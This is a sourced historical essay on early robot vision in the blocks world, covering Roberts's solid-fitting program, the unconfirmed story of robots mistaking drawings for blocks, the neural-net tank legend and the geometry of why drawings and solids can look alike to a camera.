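# Early robot vision and drawings of blocks: what the failures showed about brittle perception

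## How early robots saw blocks

Robot vision is the use of a camera and a computer to work out what is in front of a machine and where. In the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers in the United States, Britain and Japan connected television cameras to computers and wrote programs to find toy blocks on a table. If the computer also controlled a mechanical arm, they called the setup a hand-eye system. *Computer Interpretation of Imperfect Line Data as a Three-Dimensional Scene* (Falk, 1970) defines this as a problem-solving system with a camera for input and a manipulator for output. The test setting, a table with only plain, flat-faced solids on it, is usually called the blocks world.

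According to an often-told story, a drawing of a block could fool early robots. Judging that story requires knowing what the programs did between taking in an image and reporting a block. Many followed a pattern that Lawrence Roberts set in 1963, when he was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### The laboratories

Heinrich Ernst built MIT's earliest computer-controlled hand in 1961. He gave it touch sensors instead of vision because, as he wrote, "organs for vision are too difficult to build at the present time". In an account quoted by Nilsson (2009) in *"Hand-Eye" Research*, Ernst described a nine-statement program that made the hand search the table for a box, record its position, then search for blocks and put them in the box. The blocks could lie anywhere on the table.

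Cameras came soon afterwards. Falk, writing at Stanford University in August 1970, dates the robot projects at MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute to the previous five years. The MIT group worked within Project MAC, a large computing research programme. *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene* (Guzman-Arenas, 1968), a doctoral thesis from the group, lists its equipment as a PDP-6 computer, an electronic camera, and a mechanical arm and hand. Stanford University also built a hand-eye system. The Stanford Research Institute, a separate organisation in nearby Menlo Park, mounted a camera and a laser for measuring distance on a motorised vehicle, Shakey, which moved between places and pushed blocks. According to *Shakey the robot* (Moravec, 1998), it could carry out a plan to do this over some hours "on a very good day". In December 1968 a computer conference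 in San Francisco held a panel on these projects and sold five-dollar tickets, lunch included, for a day's tour of "live robot" installations.

In Japan, Hitachi's Central Research Laboratory developed a robot in 1970 and showed it to the public at the company's technology fair that year. In *Intelligent Robot*, Ejiri, Uno and colleagues describe three steps. The robot read an assembly drawing to learn what to build, found the blocks on the table, and then planned the assembly by working out how to take the finished structure apart and reversing the order. Ejiri and colleagues explain in *An Intelligent Robot with Cognition and Decision-Making Ability* that the robot used one camera to read the plan, which was drawn in three views, and another to find the actual parts.

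The British group was the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh. Its members described an assembly robot briefly in 1973 and at length in 1975, after the department had ceased to exist. In *A Versatile Computer Controlled Assembly System*, Ambler and colleagues (1975) say that much of their effort went into letting the machine acquire its own descriptions of the parts through an overhead television camera.

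Researchers used blocks partly for practical reasons. Nilsson explains that programs could best analyse images of simple objects such as toy blocks, so the work on robot arms concentrated on stacking and unstacking them. There was also a research reason, set out in Mackworth's *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems* (1976). Although a world of flat-faced solids is artificial, it still has lighting, objects that hide parts of other objects, objects that rest on each other, and a camera that flattens everything into a picture. Researchers hoped to learn how to handle all of these together in the simplest world that contained them, then move on to what Mackworth calls "the fuzzy world of teddy bears".

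### Images, lines and junctions

A computer stores an image as a table of numbers. At Stanford, the camera picture became a grid of 333 by 256 points, each with a brightness from 0 to 15. The grid didn't record distance or where one object stopped and the next began.

Perspective projection connects the grid to the scene. A camera maps each point in space to exactly one point in the flat image, along a straight line through the lens. The mapping can't be reversed, because a point in the image determines only a line of sight, or ray, running out into the room, and the thing photographed could be anywhere along it. Anyone who wants a three-dimensional description from a single picture therefore needs something besides the picture.

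A polyhedron is a solid whose faces are all flat, such as a cube or a wedge. Polyhedra suit a camera and a small computer because their straight edges appear as straight lines in the image, and two endpoints are enough to record each line. A picture of a block can therefore be reduced to a line drawing, which is a set of lines and the points where they meet, whether a person drew them or a program extracted them from a photograph.

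A program called a line finder does the extracting. The one at Stanford, which Falk outlines, marks every point in the grid where brightness changes sharply from one neighbour to the next. It then fits straight lines to the marked points, extends the lines until they form corners, and picks out the closed areas between them, called regions. This reduces a grid of some 85,000 numbers to perhaps a dozen lines.

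A junction is a point where two or more lines meet (called a "vertex" in many early papers). Guzman-Arenas sorted junctions by shape and gave them names that lasted. Two lines make an L. Three lines make a fork if every angle is smaller than 180 degrees, an arrow if one angle is larger than 180 degrees, and a T if two of the lines form a straight line. A junction's shape gives information about the solid. The near corner of a cube with three visible faces looks like a fork, and a T usually appears where one block partly hides another.

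### Roberts's program

Roberts (1963) described his program in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, a doctoral thesis in electrical engineering that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory issued as a technical report that May. The program took a photograph and produced a list of solids with their positions, with no robot involved.

Most work on machine recognition at the time dealt with printed letters, and Roberts had tried that too. In a summary that Guzman-Arenas reprints, he says that the study of flat, abstract shapes "leads us away from, not toward" the methods needed for solid objects. Unlike flat letters, solids obey the geometry of three dimensions, and Roberts wanted to use that geometry. He wrote one program to turn a photograph into a line drawing, another to turn the drawing into a list of three-dimensional objects, and a third to draw those objects from any point of view. The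 third program is also part of the history of computer graphics. History of Information's *Lawrence Roberts Publishes "Machine Perception of Three Dimensional Solids"* repeats the judgement that the report contained the first algorithm for removing hidden surfaces from a perspective picture.

The second program had to find which solids, stretched and placed in which way, would produce the lines in a picture. It stored models of three solids as lists of corners and faces: a cube, a wedge with a rectangular base, and a six-sided prism. It could turn a model, move it, and stretch it along any of its three axes, so the cube could represent any rectangular box, from a brick to a tile. It could also join stretched models face to face to make a compound object.

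The program could not try every possible picture, because three solids in all sizes, positions and combinations can produce an endless number of them. Roberts noticed that stretching, turning or moving a solid does not change which of its faces, edges and corners adjoin. A box of any proportions has four-sided faces, three of which meet at each corner, and a modest change of viewpoint does not change which faces the camera sees. The program could therefore look first for a familiar pattern of adjoining shapes and take measurements afterwards.

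Mackworth (1975), in *How to See a Simple World*, goes through the search in detail. It rests on what Roberts called an approved polygon, a region with the shape of a model's face. For the three stock solids, that means any region with three, four or six sides and no inward dents. The program looked for the largest telling fragment of the drawing that it could find, in this order:

1. a junction with three approved polygons around it;
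2. a line with an approved polygon on each side;
3. an approved polygon with one extra line leaving a corner;
4. failing all of those, a point with three lines coming from it.

Once it had a fragment, the program tried the cube, then the wedge, then the prism, until it found a model with the same arrangement of faces and edges. It then paired each point in the fragment with the matching corner of the model. This pairing was only a guess, for instance that seven points in the fragment were seven corners of a box.

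The next step was to calculate what would have to be done to the model to make the guess true. Roberts wrote each corner as four numbers, its three coordinates followed by a 1. With this device, stretching, turning, moving and even perspective all become multiplications by a matrix, a square table of numbers. Let R be the matrix that turns the stock model into the actual object, which is unknown, and P the matrix that turns the object into its picture, which is known because the position and optics of the camera are known. A model corner v then lands in the picture at

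v × R × P = v × H, where H = RP.

The result also has four numbers. Dividing by the last gives the picture coordinates, and this division makes distant things look small. Falk multiplies in the opposite order and writes H = PT, but the two forms are equivalent.

H maps points of the model directly to points of the picture, and the program needed at least four pairs of matching points to calculate it. Stretching the model takes three numbers, one for each axis, and turning and moving it take three each, which makes nine. One picture can determine only eight of them, because a larger object at a proportionally greater distance looks exactly the same. Each pair of points gives two equations, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical, so four pairs give the eight equations needed.

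With more than four pairs, usually no H satisfies all of them exactly. The program then used a least-squares fit, taking the H with the smallest total squared error, and tested the model by the error that remained. If the corners of the transformed model fell close to the points in the picture, the model passed. If not, the program dropped it and went back to searching. Accounts differ slightly on how the program chose the final model. Mackworth says it tried models in sequence and rejected those with too large an error, while Falk says it compared the candidates and chose the one with the smallest error.

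Once the program had accepted an H, it recovered the object by undoing the camera's part, R = HP⁻¹, where P⁻¹ is the inverse of P. This gave the object's shape and its direction from the camera, but not its distance or, therefore, its size. To find the distance, Roberts assumed that the object was standing on something, which later authors call the support hypothesis. The program took the surface of the object that faced most nearly downwards and required it to lie in the ground plane, a flat surface at a known distance below the camera. Only one distance puts the object's base in that plane, and that distance determines the object's size. The result depended on the assumption being correct. If someone had held a block in the air between the camera and the table, the same calculation would have placed it on the table, farther away and larger than it was.

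The program analyzed compound objects in several rounds. When a model passed the test, the program projected the whole model onto the picture, including edges not used in the guess, deleted the lines that the model accounted for, and started again on the rest. Mackworth works through an example in which no junction has three approved polygons around it, but two lines have approved polygons on both sides. The program tries a stretched cube at the first of these lines and then at the second, but the error is too large both times. It then tries a single polygon with an extra line at one corner. The five points of this fragment fit a stretched cube exactly, so the program removes that piece and then finds two more, which makes the object three solids joined together.

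Mackworth also found drawings that would have defeated the method, by reading the published description closely rather than running the program. The example just given comes out right only because of perspective. Edges that are parallel on a real box converge slightly in the picture, and this convergence shows that the first guess is wrong. If the lines had been parallel in the picture, a box would have fitted perfectly and the rest of the analysis would have gone wrong. Roberts had claimed that his process did not depend on perspective, and Mackworth thinks he was mistaken. In another drawing, the program removes a box from the top of an object when it should have started elsewhere, because it always tries the cube before the wedge. In a third, a plain wedge sitting on a box, every guess fails and the program returns nothing.

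According to Falk, Roberts did not make the test very hard. The scenes were all quite simple, and the line drawings that reached the second program had no missing lines. Roberts himself called the photograph-reading program the most restrictive part of his system, and thought the other two could handle almost any arrangement of flat-faced objects. His results are good evidence that the geometry works on clean lines, but much weaker evidence that the system works on photographs in general.

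Roberts's program assumed that the lines it received came from solid objects. Guzman-Arenas gives the main restriction on its input as a requirement that the lines be a perspective projection of the surface boundaries of three-dimensional, flat-faced objects. If a solid could account for the lines, the program reported that solid without checking whether the lines met this requirement. People at MIT knew that the assumption would not always hold for real surfaces. A list of unsolved problems that Guzman-Arenas adapted from a 1967 report by Marvin Minsky, his thesis supervisor, includes the need to tell two-dimensional "decorations", such as textures and markings on a surface, from real three-dimensional features.

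The other assumption was that the objects were on the stock list. The program could output an arrangement of boxes, wedges and prisms, or it could fail to produce a result. It could not classify its input as a sheet of paper with lines on it, or as something for which it had no model.

### One program for lines, another for solids

Roberts's division of the work, with one program to find lines and another to interpret them, became standard. In 1968, Guzman-Arenas listed the parts he thought made up a complete vision system. The first were preprocessing programs to find lines and merge their ends into junctions, followed by programs to discard shadows, group regions into bodies, name each body, and locate it in space so that the arm could pick it up. He contributed the grouping program, SEE, which took a line drawing and reported which regions belonged to the same solid. Falk's system at Stanford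 also started from a line drawing, which his colleagues' routines extracted from the camera image. Its list of known objects held nine solids of fixed size.

The division let researchers work on interpretation without waiting for more reliable line finders. When Guzman-Arenas wrote his thesis, the programs that would "eventually" feed camera images to SEE did not exist yet, so he entered his test scenes by hand. One scene, R3, has fourteen junctions and seven regions. For each junction he typed two coordinates and a list of the surrounding regions and junctions, and he told the program which region was the background. This was SEE's entire input, with no photograph or brightness values. Such a list looks the same whether it came from a camera image of real blocks or from a pencil drawing.

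## What the sources say about robots fooled by drawings

A robot built on a program like SEE, which worked only from a list of points and regions, could in principle have mistaken a drawing of a block for a real one. The story that this happened in a laboratory remains unconfirmed. No first-hand account has turned up, nor has any version that names the robot, the laboratory and the year.

### Looking for a witness

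Informal notes written for colleagues are a likely place to find an account of a robot fooled by a drawing. In *Notes on a Visit to M.I.T*, Baumgart (1969) described three days of demonstrations and conversations at MIT that July for readers at Stanford. He was frank about equipment that didn't work, and he mentioned a researcher who was cataloguing "Robot diseases and real-world distortions", but he didn't mention a robot fooled by a drawing. He could easily have missed such a story in three days, though it would have suited his notes.

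The closest anecdote appears in *Hackers* (Levy, 2010), a history of early programmers first published in 1984. Programmers at MIT had connected a television camera and a mechanical arm to a computer and got the arm to catch a ping-pong ball, and later to swat one with a paddle. The camera needed bright floodlights. Bill Bennett, the machinist who worked on the laboratory's robot arms, recalled that Marvin Minsky once stepped into the arm's reach. The program mistook the glare from Minsky's bald head for a large ball, and the arm nearly hit him. The story has a named source who worked in the building, but Levy doesn't say whether Bennett saw the incident, and the book appeared well over a decade after it. The story also doesn't involve a drawing or a block.

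Baumgart's notes, written at the time, support another of Levy's stories, but nothing comparable exists for the one about the drawing of a block. Levy writes that David Silver, a teenager who had dropped out of school to spend his days at the laboratory, built a two-wheeled robot about a foot long that pushed a wallet across the floor. A separate camera watched the robot, and the program located it by subtracting one image from another to find what had moved. Baumgart's notes describe Silver as a high school dropout with a computer-controlled "mouse" that herded balls of paper around the floor, and add that he was considering "motion by pointwise subtraction". The two accounts differ on what the robot pushed but agree on the person, the place, the kind of machine and the method.

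Two sources that describe films from the Stanford and MIT laboratories also do not mention a robot mistaking a drawing for a block. Baumgart (2016) lists seven films connected with the Stanford laboratory, including a silent one from 1972 of a robot hand stacking toy cubes and one from 1969 of an arm controlled by spoken commands. MIT CSAIL's *Various MIT AI Lab Research (AI Film #4)* describes an arm handling toy blocks on a table. Laboratories mostly filmed what worked, so the absence of such a failure from their films is weak evidence that it never occurred. An account may still turn up in an oral history, a memoir or one of the long general histories of the field.

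### Reading, misreading and reaching

The story conflates three different events: someone deliberately gives a program a drawing, a program misreads a drawing, and a robot arm reaches for a drawing.

Researchers routinely gave programs drawings. A year after his thesis, Guzman-Arenas still had no camera input for SEE. Baumgart found him complaining that he couldn't get his drawings into the machine and wanting "some real input". Richard Greenblatt, a programmer in the same laboratory, was writing a line finder. He told Baumgart that it was meant to produce input for SEE, which he would rewrite in machine code. Bill Gosper, another programmer there, thought SEE was useless because nobody could generate its input and he didn't know what to do with its output.

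The drawing was the intended input in all of this work. When SEE grouped the regions of a drawn cube into one body, it worked as designed. Someone watching a demonstration might say the computer had taken a drawing for a block, which would be loosely accurate, but nobody had deceived the program.

Misreadings were common enough for people at MIT to have a name for them. According to Baumgart, Minsky was working on "Guzman" anomalies, and a summer worker was trying to remove shadows from the program's data by examining the junctions and brightness values around inconsistent places. Mackworth's drawings that would have defeated Roberts's program are also examples. In these cases a program assigns regions to the wrong body or fits the wrong solids to the lines, so it mistakes one arrangement of solids for another, and the question of whether there are any solids at all doesn't come up.

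For a robot arm to reach for a drawing, the paper must lie in front of the camera, the programs must work out a solid and its position from the lines, and the hand must close on that position. Early in the 1960s, no hand-eye system could complete these steps even with a real block. The MIT group's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, addressed to the US defence research agency that funded the work, describes a time "several years ago" when the group was struggling to make a computer see anything at all. Its members were proud of a first demonstration in which the computer saw a single cube well enough to add it to a tower. The cube had to stand apart from everything else, in good light and without shadows.

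Progress was quick after that. MIT Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* describes a new arm with a shoulder, three elbows and eight movable joints, which could reach around obstacles. In July 1969 Gosper could demonstrate the machine picking up cubes, and Greenblatt had worked full time for two weeks on a demonstration of copying a tower. By the year before the ARPA proposal, the machine could look at a pile of blocks that partly hid one another, take the pile apart and rebuild it in mirror image. The blocks didn't have to be a particular size. So from the end of the 1960s MIT had the equipment to try the experiment with a drawing, but there is no record that anyone did.

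### The Hitachi robot

One robot of the period, built by Hitachi, did look at drawings of blocks. It took its instructions from an assembly drawing, and it never had to distinguish a drawing from a block.

The project grew out of a failed attempt by Hitachi's Central Research Laboratory, begun in 1964, to automate wire bonding, a step in the assembly of transistors. Ejiri, Miyatake and colleagues (2000) recall in *Evolution of Real-time Image Processing in Practical Applications* that they combined a microscope with a rotating drum with two slits, and measured the light reflected from the transistor's surface. This gave the chip's position and orientation correctly about 95 percent of the time, which was not often enough to replace human workers. They gave up after two years and concluded that a machine needed to capture a whole image before reducing it.

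In 1968 the laboratory began research on what it called flexible machines, which were meant to understand what the user wanted, understand the objects and surroundings, and decide what to do. The robot of 1970 had all three functions. Koga, Hosoda and Moriya (2009) call it HIVIP Mk.1 in *ヒューマノイド* ("Humanoid"), a review in Hitachi's own journal. They explain the motive by comparison with ordinary industrial robots, which repeated fixed movements and could not recognise where a part lay or plan how to fit parts together.

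The user told the robot what to build by showing a camera a three-view plan. Such a plan shows an object flat from three directions, typically the front, the top and the side, so a box appears as three rectangles. No single view contains all three dimensions, so the program has to combine them, for instance by taking the width and height from the front view and the depth from the top. Ejiri reports that the computer worked out how the finished structure was arranged in space and then broke it down into its parts. This description became the robot's goal.

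The other camera was pointed at the table, where blocks lay in arbitrary positions. The computer used its image to work out the shape, position and orientation of each block. It looked for the parts that the plan required and confirmed their geometry. The program then used the goal from one camera and the starting position from the other to work out the order of assembly, and the jointed mechanical hand carried it out. The system handled only simple polyhedra.

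The builders decided in advance that the robot would treat images from the plan camera as drawings to follow and images from the table camera as real material to work with. The arrangement worked, but it doesn't show what the block-finding program would have reported if someone had put a realistic picture of a block on the table. The robot's own plans couldn't have tested this, because three flat views of a box don't look like a box on camera.

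Popular accounts described the robot correctly. Creative Computing's *The Thinking Computer* (1977) describes both cameras and contrasts this arrangement with the MIT robot, whose camera viewed a real example of the structure it was to copy. The story may have started when a listener turned "the robot looked at a drawing of blocks and then reached for the blocks" into "the robot reached for a drawing of blocks", but this is a guess, and no source shows that it happened.

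Looking back after thirty years, Ejiri and colleagues called the robot "nothing more than an expensive toy". They single out its extremely slow image processing as the significant problem. They responded by building special circuits that reduced the picture to black and white and kept only the last few scan lines in memory. By 1972 Hitachi had a bolting robot for the moulds of concrete piles and a machine that found defects in printed circuit boards. In 1973 it had fully automatic transistor assembly, a job that the slits and the drum had failed to do.

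### The tank legend

A similar story about a different kind of machine has a much better documented history. In its usual form, the US Army wants a neural network, a program that adjusts itself using labelled examples, to recognise photographs that contain tanks. The network sorts the original photographs perfectly but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that all the tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

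Minsky told a version of this story in an interview recorded in January 2011, available as Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. In his version, the machine was a perceptron, an early type of neural network, and the photographs showed a forest with and without camouflaged tanks. The perceptron scored perfectly, but a few hours later the researchers found that it was measuring the total amount of light, which differed because one roll of film had been developed slightly darker than the other. The weather plays no part in his version. Minsky places the event at "one of our research institutions" and gives no name or year.

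Just before this, Minsky tells another story about a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that a lower corner of the page tended to have a single whole note in one set and four quarter notes in the other. His friend checked the data and confirmed that the perceptron had used this difference. Minsky doesn't name the friend, but he describes what he saw, how he worked it out and who checked it, whereas he tells the tank story as something that happened to other people.

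Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects about two dozen versions of the story. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The photographs come from satellites, aircraft or the ground, and the giveaway is cloud, shadow, the time of day or the film. Researchers discover the mistake within hours, the Pentagon finds it in its own tests, or it comes out during a demonstration for officers. People who cite a source cite a recent one, often Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of artificial intelligence, and the citations go no further back. In a 1992 article, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart call the story a "legend". In a book from the same year, Hubert Dreyfus tells it in nearly the same words but doesn't call it a legend. The story isn't in the book's original 1972 edition.

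The best candidate for the story's origin comes from an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network trained to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin remembered standing up and saying that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He doesn't say that anyone tested his suggestion. Levy describes Fredkin as a close friend of Minsky's, so Minsky may have heard the story from him, but neither man says so.

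Fredkin didn't name the speaker, but Branwen thinks the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at Philco-Ford, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If this was the project, Fredkin's explanation was probably wrong. An earlier report from the group discusses processing the photographs with a Laplacian, which in its simplest form adds up the brightness of a point's four neighbours and subtracts four times the brightness of the point itself. If the whole picture becomes brighter by an amount c, both quantities rise by 4c and the result stays the same. A network that receives only these results can't detect the picture's overall brightness.

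On this reconstruction, people repeated Fredkin's question as though it were a finding, and later tellers added the missing details, such as how the researchers discovered their mistake. Branwen documents a similar change in a more recent case. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its decisions. A year later, an article described the classifier as a network that had gone wrong by accident. People could have created the drawing story in the same way, by describing an experimenter's deliberate choice of input as a machine's error.

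### What an unsourced story can support

Some people tell the tank story while admitting that it may be false. Neil Fraser, whose 1998 version Branwen quotes, wrote that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem so well. This is a fair defence of the story as an illustration, because a reader can understand how badly chosen photographs would mislead a network without believing that an army ever took them.

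Branwen objects that people use the story for more than illustration. An invented case doesn't show how often a fault occurs or how serious it is, and researchers can't test a remedy on it. It may also lead people to expect obvious, amusing failures and leave them unprepared for ones that are harder to spot. Real cases are available, including one that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes from his own project, which used photographs of 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol. Student workers photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image areas it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

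Writers use the story of a robot fooled by a drawing of a block both as an illustration and as evidence. It is sound as an illustration, because Roberts's program worked in a way that could have led it to report a solid from lines on paper. Showing that a particular robot made this mistake requires a witness or a record. Even a confirmed incident would be almost no evidence that perception which works in a laboratory generally fails elsewhere, because that claim depends on how systems performed over many trials when conditions changed.

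Critics of the early systems could make their case without the story. In 1985 the vision researcher Tomaso Poggio told the *Harvard Crimson* that the most successful artificial eyes had handled only "blocks and cubes painted a uniform color under controlled lighting" (Cook 1985, *MIT: Making Computers Smarter Than Humans*). In 2017, according to a *New York Times* article that Branwen quotes, Poggio illustrated a similar point with a version of the tank story in which the American tanks were photographed in sunshine and the Russian tanks under cloud. Readers can check his 1985 remark against published descriptions of the robots, but there is no laboratory, date or report to look up for the tank story.

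## The view that a camera cannot tell a good drawing from a block

There is no record of a robot reaching for a drawing, but a program like Roberts's could have reported a block when shown a drawing of one. On one view, that report would have been a correct reading of ambiguous evidence, because a good enough drawing and a block give a camera the same image, and a table in a robot laboratory is far more likely to hold a block. People also see solids in line drawings, which suggests that the tendency isn't limited to crude machines.

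The geometry behind this view is exact, but it applies to fewer drawings than one might expect, and the evidence from people supports only part of the view.

### Two scenes with the same image

The lens is at the origin, with x running to the right, y upwards and z straight ahead. With a focal length of 1, perspective projection sends a point (x, y, z) to the image point (x/z, y/z). An example block has one corner at (1, 1, 4) and another directly behind it at (1, 1, 5). A flat sheet of paper with two dots of ink on it then replaces the block, facing the lens at depth 2.

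| Point | Position in space | Position in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Near corner of the block | (1, 1, 4) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Far corner of the block | (1, 1, 5) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| First ink dot | (0.5, 0.5, 2) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Second ink dot | (0.4, 0.4, 2) | (0.2, 0.2) |

The two corners are one unit apart in depth and the two dots are at the same depth, yet each dot has the same image point as its corner. Each dot lies where the line from the lens to its corner crosses the paper. Its coordinates are the corner's three coordinates multiplied by d/z, where d is the depth of the paper and z is the depth of the corner. This multiplier is 2/4 for the near corner and 2/5 for the far one. It cancels out because projection divides by depth.

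The same rule applies to the whole block. For a cube with edges of length 1, the near face becomes a square of side 0.5 on the paper and the far face a square of side 0.4. Any edge of the cube lies in a plane with the lens, and that plane cuts the paper in a straight line, so joining the dots with a ruler reproduces the edges.

A flat print can produce the same camera image as any scene, not just a block. Each point in an image records the light that arrives along one ray. Someone could take a single image of a scene, work out where each ray crosses a sheet of paper, and print the recorded brightness there. Under even lighting, and apart from the limits of ink and paper, a camera in the right place would record the same image from the print. A program that receives only that image must give the same answer for the print and the scene, however good the program is. Moving the camera would distinguish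 them, because near points in the scene shift more in the image than far ones.

*A Counterexample to the Theory that Vision Recovers Three-Dimensional Scenes* (Marill, 1988) quotes Berthold Horn's textbook *Robot Vision*, which describes recovering a solid from a line drawing as finding how far along its ray each corner lies. Every line drawing therefore has at least one solution that is not a solid, in which all the corners lie on a single flat sheet.

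A solid object can also look the same as an impossible drawing. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three bars that seem to join at right angles in a way no solid triangle could. In *Perceptual illusions and brain models*, the psychologist Richard Gregory shows a wooden object that gives the eye the same image as the drawing when seen from one position. It still looks impossible from there, even to someone who knows its true shape.

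### What an exact match requires

The sheet in the example stands upright and faces the lens. A drawing left on a table is usually at a slant to the camera, which distorts its image. Suppose the camera is 2 units above the table and points straight ahead, and a square of side 1 drawn on the paper runs from depth 4 to depth 5. In the image, the near side of the square is 0.25 wide and the far side 0.2, but the two sides are only 0.1 apart. The square front of a drawn cube would look squashed in the same way.

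Roberts's program might have rejected such a drawing. A box can show seven corners at once, which give fourteen picture coordinates, and the program had only eight quantities to adjust in fitting them. Fitting a box to a squashed drawing would therefore usually leave an error, and the program would reject the box if that error exceeded the limit it allowed.

To fool the camera exactly, the artist has to reverse the distortion. If a block's vertical edge is 1 unit high and stands on the same table at depth 4, directly in front of the camera, the ray through its top corner meets the table at depth 8. The artist therefore has to draw the edge as a line running away from the camera for 4 units, four times the edge's height. The drawing would look badly stretched from anywhere else in the room.

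Painters have made pictures for a single viewpoint on a much larger scale. Andrea Pozzo's fresco in the church of Sant'Ignazio in Rome extends the hall's real architecture with imaginary architecture. According to WebExhibits, Pozzo projected it onto the curved ceiling to suit one spot in the nave, marked by a disk of yellow marble.

An overhead camera, like the one at Edinburgh, points straight down at the paper and avoids the slant. But the usual drawing of a cube shows three faces, and a camera directly above a block on a table captures little more than the top face. From that angle, the drawing could only match a cube balanced on a corner.

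The match also ends at the edge of the paper, where the camera records the sheet's border, any shadow the sheet casts, and the real table beyond. A picture avoids this only if it fills the camera's view or, like Pozzo's, continues convincingly from its surroundings.

The faces of a real block usually differ in brightness, so in a camera image an edge between two faces is a step from one shade of grey to another. In a line drawing, the edge is a thin dark stroke with the same white on both sides. A photograph or a shaded painting can reproduce the steps, but a pencil outline can't. The outline becomes equivalent to the block only after a line finder has reduced both to lists of lines and discarded the brightness values that differed. A camera therefore can't distinguish a block from a photograph of it printed to suit the viewpoint, but it does record a difference between a block and an ordinary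 line drawing.

### Guessing and illusion

A robot has to act even when the evidence is ambiguous, and Gregory argued that a sensible way of choosing will sometimes go wrong. In his 1967 paper *Will Seeing Machines Have Illusions?*, he concluded that any machine that goes beyond its data by forming hypotheses will have illusions.

*Perceptual illusions and brain models* argues that people can see depth in a flat image, even though it could represent infinitely many solid shapes, because the world contains a limited variety of objects and there is usually a "best bet". Gregory proposes that the brain stores models of typical objects, uses a few features of the image to select one, and then scales it to suit the object's apparent size and distance.

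He lists the advantages of such a system over one that responds directly to its input. It can work from little information, because a few key features are enough to identify an object. It can also predict, keep working when the input briefly stops, and act on properties that no image contains. But it makes mistakes when the stored model doesn't suit the occasion. If the system selects the wrong model, it takes a shadow for an object or sees faces in a fire. If it selects the right model but scales it wrongly, it gets the size or distance wrong.

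Roberts's program fits this description closely, though Roberts wrote it without reference to illusions. It selected one of its stored solids and then scaled it to fit. Mistaking a drawing for a box would be an error of selection, and misjudging the size of a block held in the air would be an error of scaling.

Gregory thought that illusions of this sort came from the problem itself and would appear in any brain or machine that solved it efficiently. He distinguished them from errors that depend on the particular make-up of the brain. The same distinction applies to programs, so his argument excuses only the errors that come from the problem. An error that follows from having a single image is unavoidable for any program with that image, but a later program could avoid errors caused by having three solids on the list or by ignoring the border of the paper.

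Reporting a block is the best guess when blocks are more common than pictures that perfectly match them. Suppose a camera looks at a thousand scenes, of which 999 contain a block and one contains a perfectly matched picture of a block. The images are the same, so they don't change the odds, and a program that always reports a block is right 999 times. A block is even more likely if the sheets of paper in the laboratory are there by chance, because very few of them will carry a picture drawn for exactly that camera position.

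The calculation fails when somebody has a reason to present pictures. Spoofing means presenting a picture or other stand-in so that a vision system reports an object that isn't there. The deceiver chooses the picture, the position and the moment, so how often the table held real blocks in the past is a poor guide. The early programs also did not weigh the odds, since Roberts's program could not report a flat sheet. Roberts had assumed that it would be shown real blocks when he chose its input.

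### Why lines look like solids to people

People see a cube in a few pen strokes, even though the strokes look little like a photograph of a cube. In *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, Hertzmann (2020) hypothesizes that human vision interprets a line drawing as if it were a realistic image of a scene with particular materials and lighting, without using a special method for drawings.

The scene in question contains only matte white objects, and the only light is a lamp at the viewer's own position, like a miner's headlamp. The brightness of a point p on a surface is then

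I = n · (c − p) / ‖c − p‖,

where c is the position of the viewer and n is a line of length 1 pointing straight out from the surface at p. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the direction that the surface faces and the direction to the viewer. A patch that faces the viewer has a brightness of 1 and looks white. Where a rounded object curves out of sight, the surface is edge-on to the viewer, the brightness falls to 0, and a dark band appears. Drawing a pen along the darkest bands turns the image into something very like an artist's outline. In a 2008 study that Hertzmann cites, Cole and colleagues asked artists to draw three-dimensional models, and methods of this kind predicted most of the lines that they drew.

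A second part of the hypothesis is that the ability to understand real scenes brings with it the ability to understand drawings. *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (Hertzmann, 2021) extends this to any system that can understand real images, whether evolved or engineered. In the earlier paper's informal trial, a network trained to estimate depth from photographs and film gave plausible results for some drawings and poor ones for others. If the hypothesis is right, a machine that understands real scenes will see solids in drawings as a side effect, and it would be surprising if it never did.

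A cube, such as a toy block, is one of the hardest cases for the hypothesis. Each flat face points in one direction, so the headlamp lights it almost evenly and no dark band forms where it meets the next face. Hertzmann suggests that people may read the outline of a drawn cube as very slightly rounded corners. There are three suggestions for the inner edges: people learn to read them, see them as black markings on a white solid, or see them as thin grooves that little light enters. Under the second suggestion, the lines fit two scenes equally well, a white cube with its edges marked and a flat surface with lines on it. Hertzmann calls the choice between a flat scene with complex markings and a solid scene with simple ones "a basic problem in perception".

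The early programs don't test the hypothesis, because they had no ability to understand real scenes that could also let them read drawings. Their interpreting stages took lines as input from the start. They are closer to an older idea, that drawings work because the brain responds to lines as it does to the edges in a natural image. Hertzmann rejects this as an account of people because it would require human vision to ignore nearly everything in the image except a few edges. To people, a thin black line often looks quite different from the boundary of a dark shape against a light background. The older idea describes the robots rather well, because a line finder of the 1960s did ignore nearly everything except edges.

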